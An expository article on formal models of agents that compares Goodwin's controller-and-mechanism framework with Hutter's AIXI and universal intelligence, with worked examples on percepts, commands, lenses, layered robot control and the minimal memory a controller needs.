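# Controllers, mechanisms and percept-command interfaces in formal models of agents

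## Agents, environments and the theory around AIXI

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives signals from its surroundings and acts on those surroundings. Some formal theories split the agent into a controller, which chooses what to do, and a mechanism of sensors and effectors, which connects the controller to the world. Richard Goodwin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the fullest statement of this split in 1993. Marcus Hutter's theories, developed since 2000 around an idealised agent named AIXI, are simpler. They have one agent, one environment and one channel between them, with no separate mechanism.

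A thermostat shows the split between controller and mechanism. Goodwin (1993), in *Formalizing Properties of Agents*, counts thermostats as agents alongside autonomous robots and programs that retrieve information from databases, and gives a thermostat the task of keeping a room between 20 and 22 degrees Celsius. In an ordinary thermostat, a thermometer turns the room's temperature into a reading and a switch turns the heating on or off. The rule connecting them determines the switch's setting, perhaps "on below 20, off above 22, otherwise as before". To follow the last part of that rule, the device has to store one bit, whether the heating is on.

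The rule and its stored bit make up the controller, the part of an agent that receives percepts, keeps a memory and issues commands. The thermometer and the switch make up the mechanism, the agent's sensors and effectors. A percept is the complete signal the controller receives at one time step, here a temperature reading. A command is the signal the controller sends to the mechanism at one time step, here "on" or "off". Goodwin compares the controller to a person shut inside the agent with a control panel. Each pattern of lights is one percept, each combination of buttons is one command, and the person has no other access to the outside world.

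### The interaction loop

In the AIXI literature, the agent and environment take turns exchanging commands and percepts. In Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the environment sends a percept, the agent replies with a command (they call it an "action"), the environment replies with the next percept, and so on. Both sides draw their signals from finite sets. The commands might be left, right, up and down. Each percept consists of an observation and a number called the reward, so a small set of percepts might be (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0) and (hot, 0.3).

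With o for observations, r for rewards and a for commands, the record of the exchange is

o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂o₃r₃a₃…

and this record, up to the present moment, is the history. Hutter's own papers let the agent move first. Legg and Hutter do not regard the order of the first move, or the strict turn-taking, as a serious restriction.

A policy, written π, is a function that takes a history and returns the next command. If the policy is random, it returns a probability for each command. For example, π(a₂ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability that the second command is a₂, given everything exchanged before it. A deterministic policy gives probability 1 to a single command after each history. Legg and Hutter don't restrict how π arrives at its commands, so it can be a computer program, a function that no computer could calculate, or a human being pressing keys.

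The environment, written μ, is the policy's counterpart and gives the probability of the next percept, μ(oₖrₖ | o₁r₁a₁…aₖ₋₁), after any history that ends with a command.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the notation with a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins, for a reward of 1 dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The guess is the command, and the percept consists of the number of heads and the winnings. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the policy "always guess 1" earns 50 cents a round on average and "always guess 2" earns 25. If the coins are biased so that each lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, "always guess 2" earns more on average. A player who does not know the bias can do better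 by counting the heads so far and changing the guess when the count is lopsided enough. This strategy is still a single policy, because a policy may use the whole history.

This freedom to look back bears on a standard assumption, the Markov property. A state description has this property if it contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next. Goodwin's example is a ball thrown into the air. Its position alone does not determine its flight, because the ball may be rising or falling, but its position and velocity together do. He therefore includes rates of change in his descriptions of the world, so that the next state depends only on the present state and on what the agent does to it. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, instead treats the complete history as the state. This preserves everything relevant in the exchange, so he need not assume that the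 latest percept is a sufficient guide to the next. However, it also means that every state occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime.

### Reward and value

Legg and Hutter used reward so that they could give one agent many different goals. Building a goal into the agent would limit it to that goal, and explaining the goal in words would require the agent to understand language. They therefore borrowed the method of animal trainers. The agent's task is always to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns reward, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

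The goal of getting as much reward as possible is ambiguous because reward arrives over time, so which agent does better can depend on when the totals are compared. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and earns 1.0 per cycle from then on. After 100 cycles the first has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles it has 936 to the first agent's 900.

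The usual remedy is to discount future rewards by multiplying a reward i steps ahead by γ^i, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps away counts as about 0.42, and the agent effectively plans only about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter object that for every such horizon there is a task that needs a longer one (five moves are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess), and they did not want a definition of intelligence with an adjustable parameter. They restrict the environments instead, admitting only those whose total reward can never exceed 1. The coin game would fail this test because it can pay a dollar a round forever. It would pass if round k paid at most 2^(−k).

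The value of a policy in an environment is then the expected sum of all rewards:

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

The E stands for the average over every history that π and μ could produce together, weighted by probability. In his definition of AIXI, Hutter keeps the sum finite more simply, by giving the agent a fixed lifetime of m cycles.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the weight on simple environments

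An agent that knows its environment μ can in principle find the best policy by going through the possibilities. The problem is harder when the agent does not know which environment it is in. Any finite history is compatible with a great many environments, so the agent needs something beyond the history to favor some over others. Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Their example is a familiar intelligence-test question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58.

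To turn "simplest" into a number, they use Kolmogorov complexity. Fix a universal machine U, an abstract computer that can run any program. The complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes U print x:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here p is a program and ℓ(p) is its length. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long string of random coin flips generally has no program shorter than one that contains the string itself. The choice of U matters only up to a constant, because switching to another universal machine adds at most the length of a fixed translating program put in front, whatever x is.

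The definition extends to computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program can calculate. These environments can still be random. For example, a very short program can calculate the odds of a fair coin, even though no program can predict its flips. If we list the computable environments as μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, the complexity K(μ) of an environment is the complexity of its number in the list, written in binary. This measures how long a description the environment needs, not how hard it is to do well in. An environment with an intricate structure is complex, but it is still easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

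The next step is to turn complexity into a weight. There are infinitely many environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Many decreasing functions of K would favour the simple ones, but the particular justification for 2^(−K) goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. If U is fed fair coin flips in place of a program, the chance that they spell out a given program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ). No program of U is the beginning of another, so a sequence of flips can match at most one, and the chances of all programs together cannot exceed 1. The sum of the weights 2^(−K) therefore cannot exceed 1 either. An environment of complexity 10 gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one of complexity 20 gets about a millionth.

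No program can compute K, a serious drawback that Hutter acknowledges. One can approach K(x) from above by finding ever shorter programs for the string x, but there is no general way to tell when one has found the shortest.

### The formulas of AIXI and of universal intelligence

AIXI is the agent that maximises expected reward while giving every computable environment a weight of this kind. Hutter (2012) writes it in one line in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In the version below, the bracket after each operator shows what it ranges over.

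aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The AIXI formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that could be the environment. U runs q on the commands a₁ to aₘ, and the last sum includes only programs whose output is exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. AIXI has already received the percepts up to the present cycle k, so a program that contradicts this history drops out, which is the only way AIXI learns. Each surviving program contributes 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length. The bracket rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from cycle k until the end of the agent's life at cycle m.

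The operators to the left of the rewards alternate between Σ, which sums over the percepts that might arrive in a cycle, and max, which picks the best command for a cycle. They alternate because the agent will have seen the percept of cycle k before it has to choose the command of cycle k + 1. The argmax gives aₖ, the command for which the rest of the expression is largest. AIXI therefore sends the command that leads to the most reward over the remaining lifetime, averaged over all programs that fit the history, with short programs counting for more. A noisy environment needs no separate treatment because it amounts to a mixture of deterministic ones.

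Universal intelligence, written Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), uses the same ingredients to grade policies. Legg and Hutter began from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and arrived at

Υ(π) = Σ(μ ∈ E) 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The set E contains all computable environments whose rewards sum to at most 1. The measure Υ(π) is the sum, over every environment μ in E, of the value V(π, μ) that the policy π achieves there multiplied by the weight 2^(−K(μ)). The weights and values are bounded so that this sum lies between 0 and 1. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess contributes only one small term to an infinite sum. According to Hutter, AIXI is the agent that maximises Υ.

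### Where the models come from

The division into agent and environment is older than any of this work. Control theory, the engineering discipline of keeping machines and processes on target, pairs a controller with a "plant", the thing it controls. Legg and Hutter remark that their framework becomes the control theory one if the terms are renamed.

Goodwin objected that people who built robots and software agents called them "reactive" or "perceptive" without agreeing on what the words meant, while theorists described agents in logics far removed from the builders' work. His report of May 1993, followed by a journal article in 1995, aims to supply a precise common vocabulary. It defines nine properties of agents, from "successful" to "sound", in Z, a notation for specifying software. To make this vocabulary possible, Goodwin separates an agent's controller from its mechanism. He argues that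 if one treats the agent as a black box, one cannot describe how well its sensors or effectors suit a task separately from the agent as a whole.

In 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined decision theory with the mathematics of program length that Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin had developed from the 1960s on. He started from what he called the "cybernetic or agent model", a control circuit with an input, an output and an internal state. He drew the agent and the environment as two computing machines, each with a private work tape, that share a pair of tapes, one for each direction. In that paper he still called reward "credit". By 2003 the agent was called AIXI, a book followed in 2005, and Legg and Hutter published the full account of their measure in 2007. Joel Veness and colleagues later built a computable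 approximation of AIXI, which learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules.

Hutter's 2000 paper cites the 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig for the idea of an agent. Goodwin is not among the paper's 44 references. This does not rule out an indirect influence, but without evidence of one, the link between Goodwin's model and the work on AIXI is only a similarity in form.

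## Percepts, commands and the mechanism between controller and world

Goodwin models the interaction between controller and world with five types and two functions. The types are primitive in Z, meaning that he names them without specifying their inner structure. A WORLD is a complete description of the environment at one instant. A CONFIGURATION describes the parts of the agent's body and their positions at that instant, such as how many arms a robot has and where each one is. A WORLD and a CONFIGURATION together make an external state. Some pairs are impossible, because an arm and a table can't be in the same place, so each environment in the model includes the set of pairs that its physical laws permit.

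PERCEPT is the type of signal that enters the controller, and COMMAND is the type that leaves it. For a robot with a camera, a bump sensor and a battery gauge, a single percept combines one reading from each, such as an image, "no contact" and "40 per cent", without losing information. The remaining type, INTERACTION, is how the mechanism affects the world when it carries out a command, such as by pushing a block with a certain strength.

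The mechanism itself is a pair of functions:

perceive : external state → percept

effects : (command, configuration) → interaction

The function perceive stands for the sensors. It must take the whole external state as input, because a camera's output depends on both the scene and where the camera points. The function effects stands for the effectors. A single piece of hardware can implement both functions. Goodwin's example is a force sensor at the end of an arm, which pushes against things and measures the push.

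A third function, consequence, belongs to the environment and stands for the laws of nature:

consequence : (external state, interaction) → next external state

The function effects takes the configuration as an input, but not the WORLD. If a wheeled robot drives from asphalt onto ice, its motor can keep turning the wheels as before. The interaction is then the same, and the skid comes from the function consequence. The body's own movements also come from consequence, because that function returns a full external state, including a new configuration. When a robot raises its arm, effects gives the pull of the motor and consequence gives the arm's new height.

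### Commands, interactions and actions

Goodwin uses his control panel to separate commands from what planning programs call actions. A command is only a signal, sent by setting the panel's switches, and a single setting may start the robot rolling forward and open its gripper at the same moment. An action in classical AI planning is named for its result, as in putOn(A, B), "put block A on block B". No button on the panel does that. To get A onto B, the person at the panel has to press many combinations in a row while watching the lights, and may still fail.

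A command also differs from the interaction it produces, since the same command can produce different interactions depending on the configuration. Suppose the person presses the button for the motor that lifts the arm. The arm pulls upward if the motor's fuse is intact, but nothing happens if the fuse, which is part of the configuration, has burnt out. Different commands can also produce the same interaction. Goodwin points out that he can push a block with his right hand or his left, and equal force has the same effect on the block with either.

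David Poole and Alan Mackworth, whose textbook on artificial intelligence calls the mechanism the agent's "body", describe in *Agents and Environments* a trading agent that keeps a home supplied with toilet paper. Its percept each day is the current price and the number of rolls in stock, and its command is the number of rolls to order. One possible rule is to order four dozen if there are fewer than five dozen in stock and the price is below 90 per cent of its average over the last 20 days, to order one dozen if there is less than a dozen left, and otherwise to order nothing. The agent might order 12 rolls at $2.10 and still not get them, because communication may break down, the store may have run out, or the price may change between the decision and the purchase.

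In Goodwin's terms, these failures happen in different places. If the household's modem is dead, and the modem counts as part of the agent's body, the effects function maps the command to no interaction, as with the fuse. If the store has run out, the agent sends the order and produces its usual interaction, but the consequence function leads to a state with no delivery. In both cases, the controller receives the same percept the next day, showing that the stock has not grown. A designer needs the distinction because a better modem helps only with the first kind of failure.

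### Aliasing and noise

The function perceive can lose information. A thermometer that rounds to whole degrees reads 20 whether the room is at 19.6 or 20.4 degrees. Perceptual aliasing occurs when several distinguishable external states produce the same percept, as they do here. A controller that has only the current percept must send the same command in all of these states, even if the right command differs between them. Memory of earlier percepts can sometimes help.

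Noise is the opposite problem, when the same situation can lead to different percepts. Because perceive is a function and gives only one output for each input, Goodwin puts the randomness into the state of the world. He asks the reader to imagine an all-knowing oracle that writes down, at the beginning of time, the outcome of every future chance event. This list becomes part of the WORLD, in variables that stay hidden until each event takes place. Suppose the thermometer is right 80 per cent of the time, one degree too high 10 per cent and one degree too low 10 per cent. The hidden list then has an entry for every reading, "right", "high" or "low", and perceive adjusts the true temperature by the current entry. Two rooms at exactly 20 degrees can give readings of 20 and 21 because their hidden entries differ.

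Goodwin divides the external states into sets whose members differ only in hidden variables, and calls states in the same set indistinguishable. Aliasing then means that states from different sets share a percept, and noise means that states from the same set have different percepts.

The more common method is to make the percept function random. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes demonstration software for agents of the AIXI family, uses a percept function that takes the environment's hidden state and gives a probability for each percept. The two methods can reproduce each other. Random percepts can be converted to Goodwin's version by drawing all the random numbers in advance and storing them in the initial state, and converted back by discarding those numbers and keeping only how often each percept occurs. Goodwin prefers the stored version because it lets him compare two agents under identical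 luck, such as how each does if the coin comes up heads. It also allows a single probability distribution over initial states to cover every chance event.

However, his formal definition of a mechanism does not enforce his statement that no agent can perceive the hidden outcomes in advance. The definition consists of perceive and effects, with no further condition. The function perceive may use hidden variables, since noise depends on them, and nothing restricts it to the present entry of the list. A sensor that reads tomorrow's coin tosses would therefore satisfy the formal definition, although the accompanying prose excludes it.

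### A changing body and unchanging functions

Goodwin's definition of a valid time step requires the agent to stay the same. The controller's memory and the external state may change, but perceive, effects and the control function cannot. At first sight this seems to rule out damage to the body, which would be a severe limitation for a model of robots.

The functions *effects* and *perceive* can stay fixed while the body changes, because the configuration they take as input includes the body's composition. If an arm moves or falls off, or a fuse blows, *effects* remains the same function and receives a different input. It already specified that a lifting command with a burnt-out fuse produces no pull, but that entry didn't apply while the fuse was intact. Likewise, a crack in a camera lens can be part of the configuration, and *perceive* then gives the corresponding blurred image.

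The model excludes any change that no configuration describes. If someone swaps the camera for one with a different lens, and the designer's set of configurations has no entry for the new lens, the functions do not cover the case. The designer can always enlarge the set to include the new lens, or even a person who tampers with the old one, but then perceive and effects must contain in advance the result of everything that could happen to the body.

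The same device can represent actions that bypass the controller. Poole and Mackworth allow a body to act this way, and their examples are a robot's stop button and human reflexes. Goodwin's model has no separate arrow for such actions, but a stop button can be part of the configuration. While it is down, the effects function turns every command into "no drive". A reflex takes an extra time step. When a person touches a hot stove, the heat is at first a fact about the WORLD, which the effects function does not take as an input. The consequence function first has to heat the hand. At the next time step, the hot hand is part of the configuration, so the effects function can pull it back whatever the command. The delay does no harm if the time steps are short.

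A bypass of this kind matters to the controller because the percepts and commands may contain no trace of it. The controller may send the command "forward" a hundred times while the robot stands still. If no sensor reports the state of the stop button, the controller cannot directly tell a pressed button from a dead motor.

### Which comes first, the percept or the command

In Goodwin's time step, the current external state produces a percept, the controller responds with a command, and the command helps to produce the next external state. Poole and Mackworth also put the percept first, so the command at time t may depend on all percepts up to and including time t, and on earlier commands. Hutter's papers put the command first, so the command of cycle k depends only on the percepts and commands of earlier cycles, and the environment then produces the percept of cycle k. Later work on AIXI,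 such as *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), keeps this order.

With p and c for Goodwin's percepts and commands, and e and a for the percepts and commands in the AIXI literature, the two sequences are

p₀ c₀ p₁ c₁ p₂ c₂ …

a₁ e₁ a₂ e₂ a₃ e₃ …

Adding an idle command at the front turns the percept-first sequence into the act-first one. Let a₁ be a command that the environment ignores, and let eₖ₊₁ = pₖ and aₖ₊₂ = cₖ for k ≥ 0, so that the act-first sequence is a₁, p₀, c₀, p₁, c₁ and so on. Every real command still depends on the same percepts as before. The first percept may contain a reward, but no command influenced it, so it adds the same amount to every policy's total and doesn't affect which policy is best. An agent with a fixed lifetime needs one extra cycle. An agent that has to learn about its environment would not know that its first command is idle, but it loses only the chance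 to learn something from that command.

The conversion in the other direction adds a blank percept p₀ at the front, a signal with no information and a reward of zero. Then pₖ = eₖ for k ≥ 1 and cₖ = aₖ₊₁ for k ≥ 0. In Goodwin's framework, perceive must return the blank in every initial state and, in general, in no other state. The initial states must therefore be distinguishable from later ones, for instance by a clock at zero.

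Both conversions preserve the rule that influence runs forward in time. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) states this rule for the act-first order, requiring that a command have no effect on earlier observations. Goodwin's command cₖ can first affect pₖ₊₁, and Hutter's aₖ can first affect eₖ. The indices differ, but in both cases the first percept a command can affect is the next one to arrive.

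Renumbering can't remove a difference in reaction time. Poole and Mackworth note that responding within the same time step makes sense when the steps are long, as with the trading agent's daily orders. When time is measured finely enough, the controller needs a while to react, so the command at time t can depend only on percepts from before t. Goodwin's convention also allows for slow controllers. The controller updates its memory at every step but need not reach a new decision each time. While it computes, it can repeat the previous command or send a null one. A controller that reacts late is therefore still a percept-first controller, though it doesn't use the latest percept. The steps only have to be short enough that nothing significant about the external state is lost between them.

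### Mechanisms that stack

A mechanism sends percepts to the controller and receives commands from it. It also receives external states from the world and sends interactions back. A second mechanism could therefore be placed between the first and the controller, with the first mechanism's percepts and commands serving as its "world".

Category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures compose, has an exact definition for such two-way maps. Niu and Spivak (2023), in *Polynomial Functors*, describe an interface by a set of positions, which an outsider can observe, and, for each position, a set of directions, which the outsider can send in. One of their examples is a coin jar with the positions "open" and "closed". At "open" the directions are penny, nickel, dime and quarter, and at "closed" there are none. A lens from an interface p to an interface q then consists of two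 parts:

- a forward function f, which takes each position i of p to a position f(i) of q;
- for each position i of p, a backward function, which takes each direction available at f(i) to a direction available at i.

Goodwin's mechanism fits this definition. External states are the positions of p and interactions are its directions, while percepts are the positions of q and commands are its directions. The forward part is the function perceive. The backward part takes a command, in a given external state x, to the interaction effects(command, configuration of x). A general lens is less restricted than Goodwin's effectors, because its backward part can use all of x, not only its configuration. The available directions can also vary with the position, as they do with the jar, whereas in *AIXIjs* the agent can send any command in any state. Niu and Spivak argue that an outsider should be able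 to observe any change in the available directions, so they let the set of directions depend on the visible position but not on the system's hidden state.

They use lenses as "wrappers". Suppose a system has states, displays positions of p and changes its state when it receives directions of p. Composing it with a lens from p to q gives a system with the same states that an outsider can operate only through q. If the system is Goodwin's world and the wrapper is his mechanism, the outsider is the controller. It sends a command c, and the external state x changes to

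consequence(x, effects(c, configuration of x)),

which is the expression in Goodwin's own definition of a time step.

Lenses compose. Given one lens from p to q and another from q to r, applying the forward functions in order and the backward functions in reverse order gives a lens from p to r. Two stacked mechanisms therefore form a single mechanism in this broader sense, and a controller at the top can treat them as one.

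Poole and Mackworth arrived at stacks for practical reasons. In *Hierarchical Control*, another part of their textbook, they reject the obvious design for a robot, in which one large perception system describes the world to one reasoning engine, which then sends commands to the motors. They argue that this design is too slow, and that slow reasoning about distant goals is hard to reconcile with the fast reactions needed to avoid obstacles. They also doubt that the world can be described independently of what one wants to do with the description. Their alternative is a hierarchy in which each layer treats the layers below as a "virtual body" that supplies it with percepts and accepts its commands. The lower layers run faster and pass a simpler description of the world upwards.

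### A delivery robot in two layers

Poole and Mackworth illustrate the hierarchy with a delivery robot that has wheels like a car, moves at constant speed and cannot stop. A position sensor gives its coordinates and heading, and a single whisker, pointing 30 degrees right of straight ahead, detects contact with an obstacle. A slightly simplified version of the robot illustrates two stacked lenses.

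The lower layer is the body. Its perceive function maps the external state to a percept containing the position, the heading and either "whisker on" or "whisker off". The body accepts the commands left, straight and right, and its effects function turns them into wheel steering.

The upper layer lies between this body and a controller that works only with coordinates. Its forward function keeps the position and drops the heading and the whisker reading. Its backward function takes the lower layer's percept and the controller's command, which is a target such as (30, 40), and selects a steering command. If the whisker is on, it selects left. Otherwise, if the target is within 11 degrees of straight ahead, it selects straight. Otherwise it selects left or right, depending on which side the target is on.

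Suppose the controller sends the target (30, 40) in four different situations, with the first coordinate running east and the second north:

| Position and heading | Whisker | Steering fuse | Controller's percept | Steering command | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), north | off | intact | (0, 0) | right | wheels steer right |
| (10, 20), north-east | off | intact | (10, 20) | straight | wheels steer straight |
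| (18, 28), north-east | on | intact | (18, 28) | left | wheels steer left |
| (18, 28), north-east | on | burnt out | (18, 28) | left | wheels keep their last angle |

In the top row the target lies about 37 degrees to the right, in the next it is straight ahead, and in the last two an obstacle takes priority over the target. The controller's command is the same in all four rows, but the upper layer turns it into three different steering commands. The lower layer then turns one of these, "left", into two different interactions.

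The example also shows two limits of stacking lenses. First, the upper layer can add aliasing but can't remove any. In the last row, the burnt-out fuse doesn't change the lower layer's percept, so no function of that percept can reveal it. Second, no upper layer can give the controller a command that stops the robot, because none of the three steering commands does.

The simplification concerns memory. In Poole and Mackworth's own design, the top layer sends a target only once, with a timeout of 200 steps. The middle layer stores the target, counts down the steps and reports whether the robot has arrived. Poole and Mackworth define a layer by three functions of its memory, the percept from below and the command from above. "Remember" gives the new memory, "command" gives the command for the layer below, and "tell" gives the percept for the layer above. Without the memory, "command" is the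 backward part of a lens. "Tell" is almost the forward part, but it may depend on the command from above, whereas in a lens the percept comes before the command.

A layer with a memory is therefore a system itself, not just a wrapper. Niu and Spivak can still represent it by placing two systems side by side and wiring them together with a lens. In their basic example, a controller and a plant are inside one box. The controller monitors the plant's output and sends signals to the plant, while an outsider interacts only with the box. In a variation set as an exercise, the controller also receives signals from outside, much as the middle layer receives targets from above. The wiring introduces a delay because the output of these systems depends only on their stored state. A signal that arrives at one step can affect the output only from the next step on, as with the slower controllers in Poole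 and Mackworth's account of time.

Stacking also reconciles two views of what a command is. Goodwin insists on switch settings, while Poole and Mackworth count "go to room 103" as a command alongside the voltage of a motor. For a controller on top of a navigation layer, "go to room 103" is one of the available switch settings. The command is still only a signal, so sending it does not guarantee that the robot reaches the room. In the delivery robot's program, the top layer moves on to the next location on its list once the middle layer has finished, even if it finished because the 200 steps ran out. The robot can therefore get through the whole list without reaching every location on it.

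## The controller and its memory

A thermostat stores one bit, and most controllers need to store more. Goodwin adds a primitive type, STATE, for the complete contents of the controller's memory at one instant, and leaves its structure and capacity open. The controller is then a single function:

control : (percept, state) → (command, next state)

At each time step, the control function takes the current percept and the current contents of the memory. It returns a command for the mechanism and new contents for the memory. An agent also has an initial state, which holds any knowledge the designer gave it in advance. The same percept in the same state always produces the same command. A designer who wants the controller to choose at random can put a coin in the WORLD and give the mechanism a sensor that reads it.

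The control function is partial, meaning it may have no output for some inputs. The designer therefore does not have to specify what happens for percepts that cannot occur in a given state. However, the controller could move into a state for which it has no instructions at all, so Goodwin adds a "sanity constraint" that the control function never produces a state it cannot accept as input.

That constraint covers states but not percepts, so a controller can satisfy it and still have no output for some percepts. Suppose a controller accepts only "wet" in state A and then moves to state B, where it accepts only "dry" and then moves back to A. It satisfies the constraint because it accepts both states it produces, but two wet readings in a row leave it without an output. A stricter condition would require an output for every percept that can arrive in each state the controller can reach.

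### Transductions and belief states

Goodwin starts with what is inside the controller, while Poole and Mackworth, in *Agents and Environments*, start with its behaviour. A transduction, as they call it, is in essence a deterministic policy, a function from the agent's history to its command. It has to be causal, so no command can depend on later percepts. The household agent's rule for ordering toilet paper is an example. In *The Agent Function*, a section from the first edition of the same textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, they suggest that a causal transduction is "the most general specification of an agent".

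The history includes the agent's own past commands, but these add no information when the transduction is deterministic. Anyone who knows the transduction and the percepts can work out the first command, then the second, and so on. Such a transduction therefore defines a function from streams of percepts to streams of commands.

An agent cannot apply a transduction directly, because it has no access to its whole history. It has only the current percept and whatever it has stored, which Poole and Mackworth call its belief state. They use "belief" very broadly. A belief state can be a counter that marks the agent's place in a list of instructions, the location where a delivery robot left a parcel, or a probability for each possible state of the world. At every step the controller has to settle what to do and what to remember, as Poole and Mackworth (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture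 2.1*, put it to their students. The "command" and "remember" functions from the delivery robot's layers make these two decisions, here without a command from above:

command : (belief state, percept) → command

remember : (belief state, percept) → next belief state

Together they give the two outputs of Goodwin's control function. The only formal difference is that Goodwin's function may be partial.

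The ordering rule compares today's price with the average over 20 days. To follow the rule exactly, a controller can store the last 20 prices and their average. Each day it adds one-twentieth of the difference between the new price and the oldest stored price to the average, and then discards the oldest price. Poole and Mackworth also describe a simpler controller that stores only the average and uses it in place of the oldest price:

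average ← average + (new price − average) / 20

The simpler controller implements a different transduction from the exact one. Suppose the price has been $2.00 for months, except for one day, 15 days ago, when it was $4.00. The true 20-day average is $2.10, so the exact controller's limit is 90 per cent of that, or $1.89. In the simpler controller, the expensive day raised the average by 10 cents, but that increase has since shrunk by 5 per cent a day to about 5 cents, so the limit is about $1.84. If the price today is $1.87 and there are 30 rolls in stock, the exact controller orders four dozen and the simpler one orders nothing.

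Different controllers can also implement the same transduction. Instead of updating the average, a controller could store the 20 prices and add them up again every day. Or it could store every price it has received and ignore all but the latest 20. All of these controllers place the same orders on the same days, so an observer who sees only their percepts and commands can't tell them apart. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, from a research fellowship called Dovetail, concerns how much such an observer can still infer. It proves that the finite automata behind policies that meet certain robustness criteria must share a structural feature.

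### How much memory a behaviour needs

Goodwin defines tasks by observable behaviour. His example of a suitable task is "Go outside and open your umbrella if it is raining", since an observer can watch the umbrella, whereas "Go outside and see if it is raining" is unsuitable because an observer cannot tell what the agent has concluded. An agent with a reliable rain sensor could do the umbrella task without memory by opening the umbrella whenever the sensor reads "wet".

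Now suppose a stray splash sometimes produces a false "wet" reading. A more cautious rule is to open the umbrella if the current and previous readings are both wet, and otherwise to close it. A controller for this rule needs two states, D (the previous reading was dry, or there was none) and W (the previous reading was wet). It starts in D.

| State | Percept | Command | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
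| D | dry | close | D |
| D | wet | close | W |
| W | dry | close | D |
| W | wet | open | W |

One state would not be enough. If the first two readings are both wet, the rule requires "close" after the first and "open" after the second. A controller with one state has only one entry for "wet", so it gives the same command both times.

Hansen, de Oliveira Costa and Rutten (2006), in *Synthesis of Mealy machines using derivatives*, explain how to find the smallest controller for any causal function. A Mealy machine is a finite automaton that gives one output for each input, like a control function with finitely many states. After a causal function has received some inputs, the remaining function maps later inputs to later outputs and is also causal. If f is the umbrella rule, the remaining rule after a dry reading is f again. After a wet reading, it is a rule g, which differs from f only in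 that it opens the umbrella if the next reading is wet. From g, another wet reading leads to g and a dry one leads back to f. Only these two rules occur, so the smallest controller has two states, one for each.

According to Hansen and colleagues, every causal function has an implementation of this kind with the fewest possible states. That number can be infinite. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, another product of the Dovetail fellowship, gives the exact condition for a finite controller. Two histories belong to the same class if the same later percepts always lead to the same commands. A deterministic behaviour has a finite controller exactly when it gives one command per percept, is causal, and has finitely many classes of histories. If there are finitely many classes, the controller can use one state for each. Two histories that bring a controller to the same state must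 belong to the same class, because it will respond to later percepts in the same way after either one. No controller can therefore have fewer states than there are classes.

A controller that reports whether a stream of bits has so far avoided two 1s in a row needs three states, because it has to track the last bit and remember any violation forever. A controller that ignores its percepts but sends a special command at every 24th step needs 24 states to count the steps. A controller that reports whether the number of 1s so far is a perfect square needs infinitely many states. Suppose it had only n states and received only 1s. Within n steps it would return to an earlier state, and from then on its reports would repeat in a cycle of at most n steps. The gaps between squares grow without limit, so the reports would eventually be wrong.

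The exact number of states also depends on a convention. In the umbrella table, the command depends on both the state and the current percept. A Moore machine, the other standard kind of automaton, first moves to its next state, which alone determines the command. As a Moore machine, the umbrella rule needs three states: one for a dry reading, one for a single wet reading and one for two or more wet readings in a row.

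Goodwin's own count is the smallest number of controller states that could produce an agent's external chronicle, which is the record of the external state at every time step. He takes this minimum over all agents with the same task and mechanism that produce the same external chronicle as the given agent from each initial state. An agent is reflexive if its minimum is one, so it behaves as if it responded only to the immediate stimulus. One agent is at least as reflexive as another with the same task if its minimum is no larger.

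This definition does not depend on how much memory the agent has. A controller might store every reading it has ever received, but if its umbrella simply opens on "wet" and closes on "dry", the agent is reflexive. Goodwin distinguishes "reflexive" from "reactive", which concerns how quickly an agent responds, though people often confuse the two terms.

Because Goodwin compares chronicles and not commands, the minimum can be smaller than the number of states the transduction needs. In a climate where the sensor never gives two wet readings in a row, the two-state umbrella controller never opens the umbrella, so a single-state controller that always sends "close" produces the same chronicle. The agent is therefore reflexive in that climate, although its transduction needs two states. It is also reflexive if the umbrella's motor is dead in every initial state and nothing can repair it, because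 the choice of controller then makes no difference. Reflexivity is a property of the whole agent at a task in an environment, so the controller's table alone is not enough to establish it.

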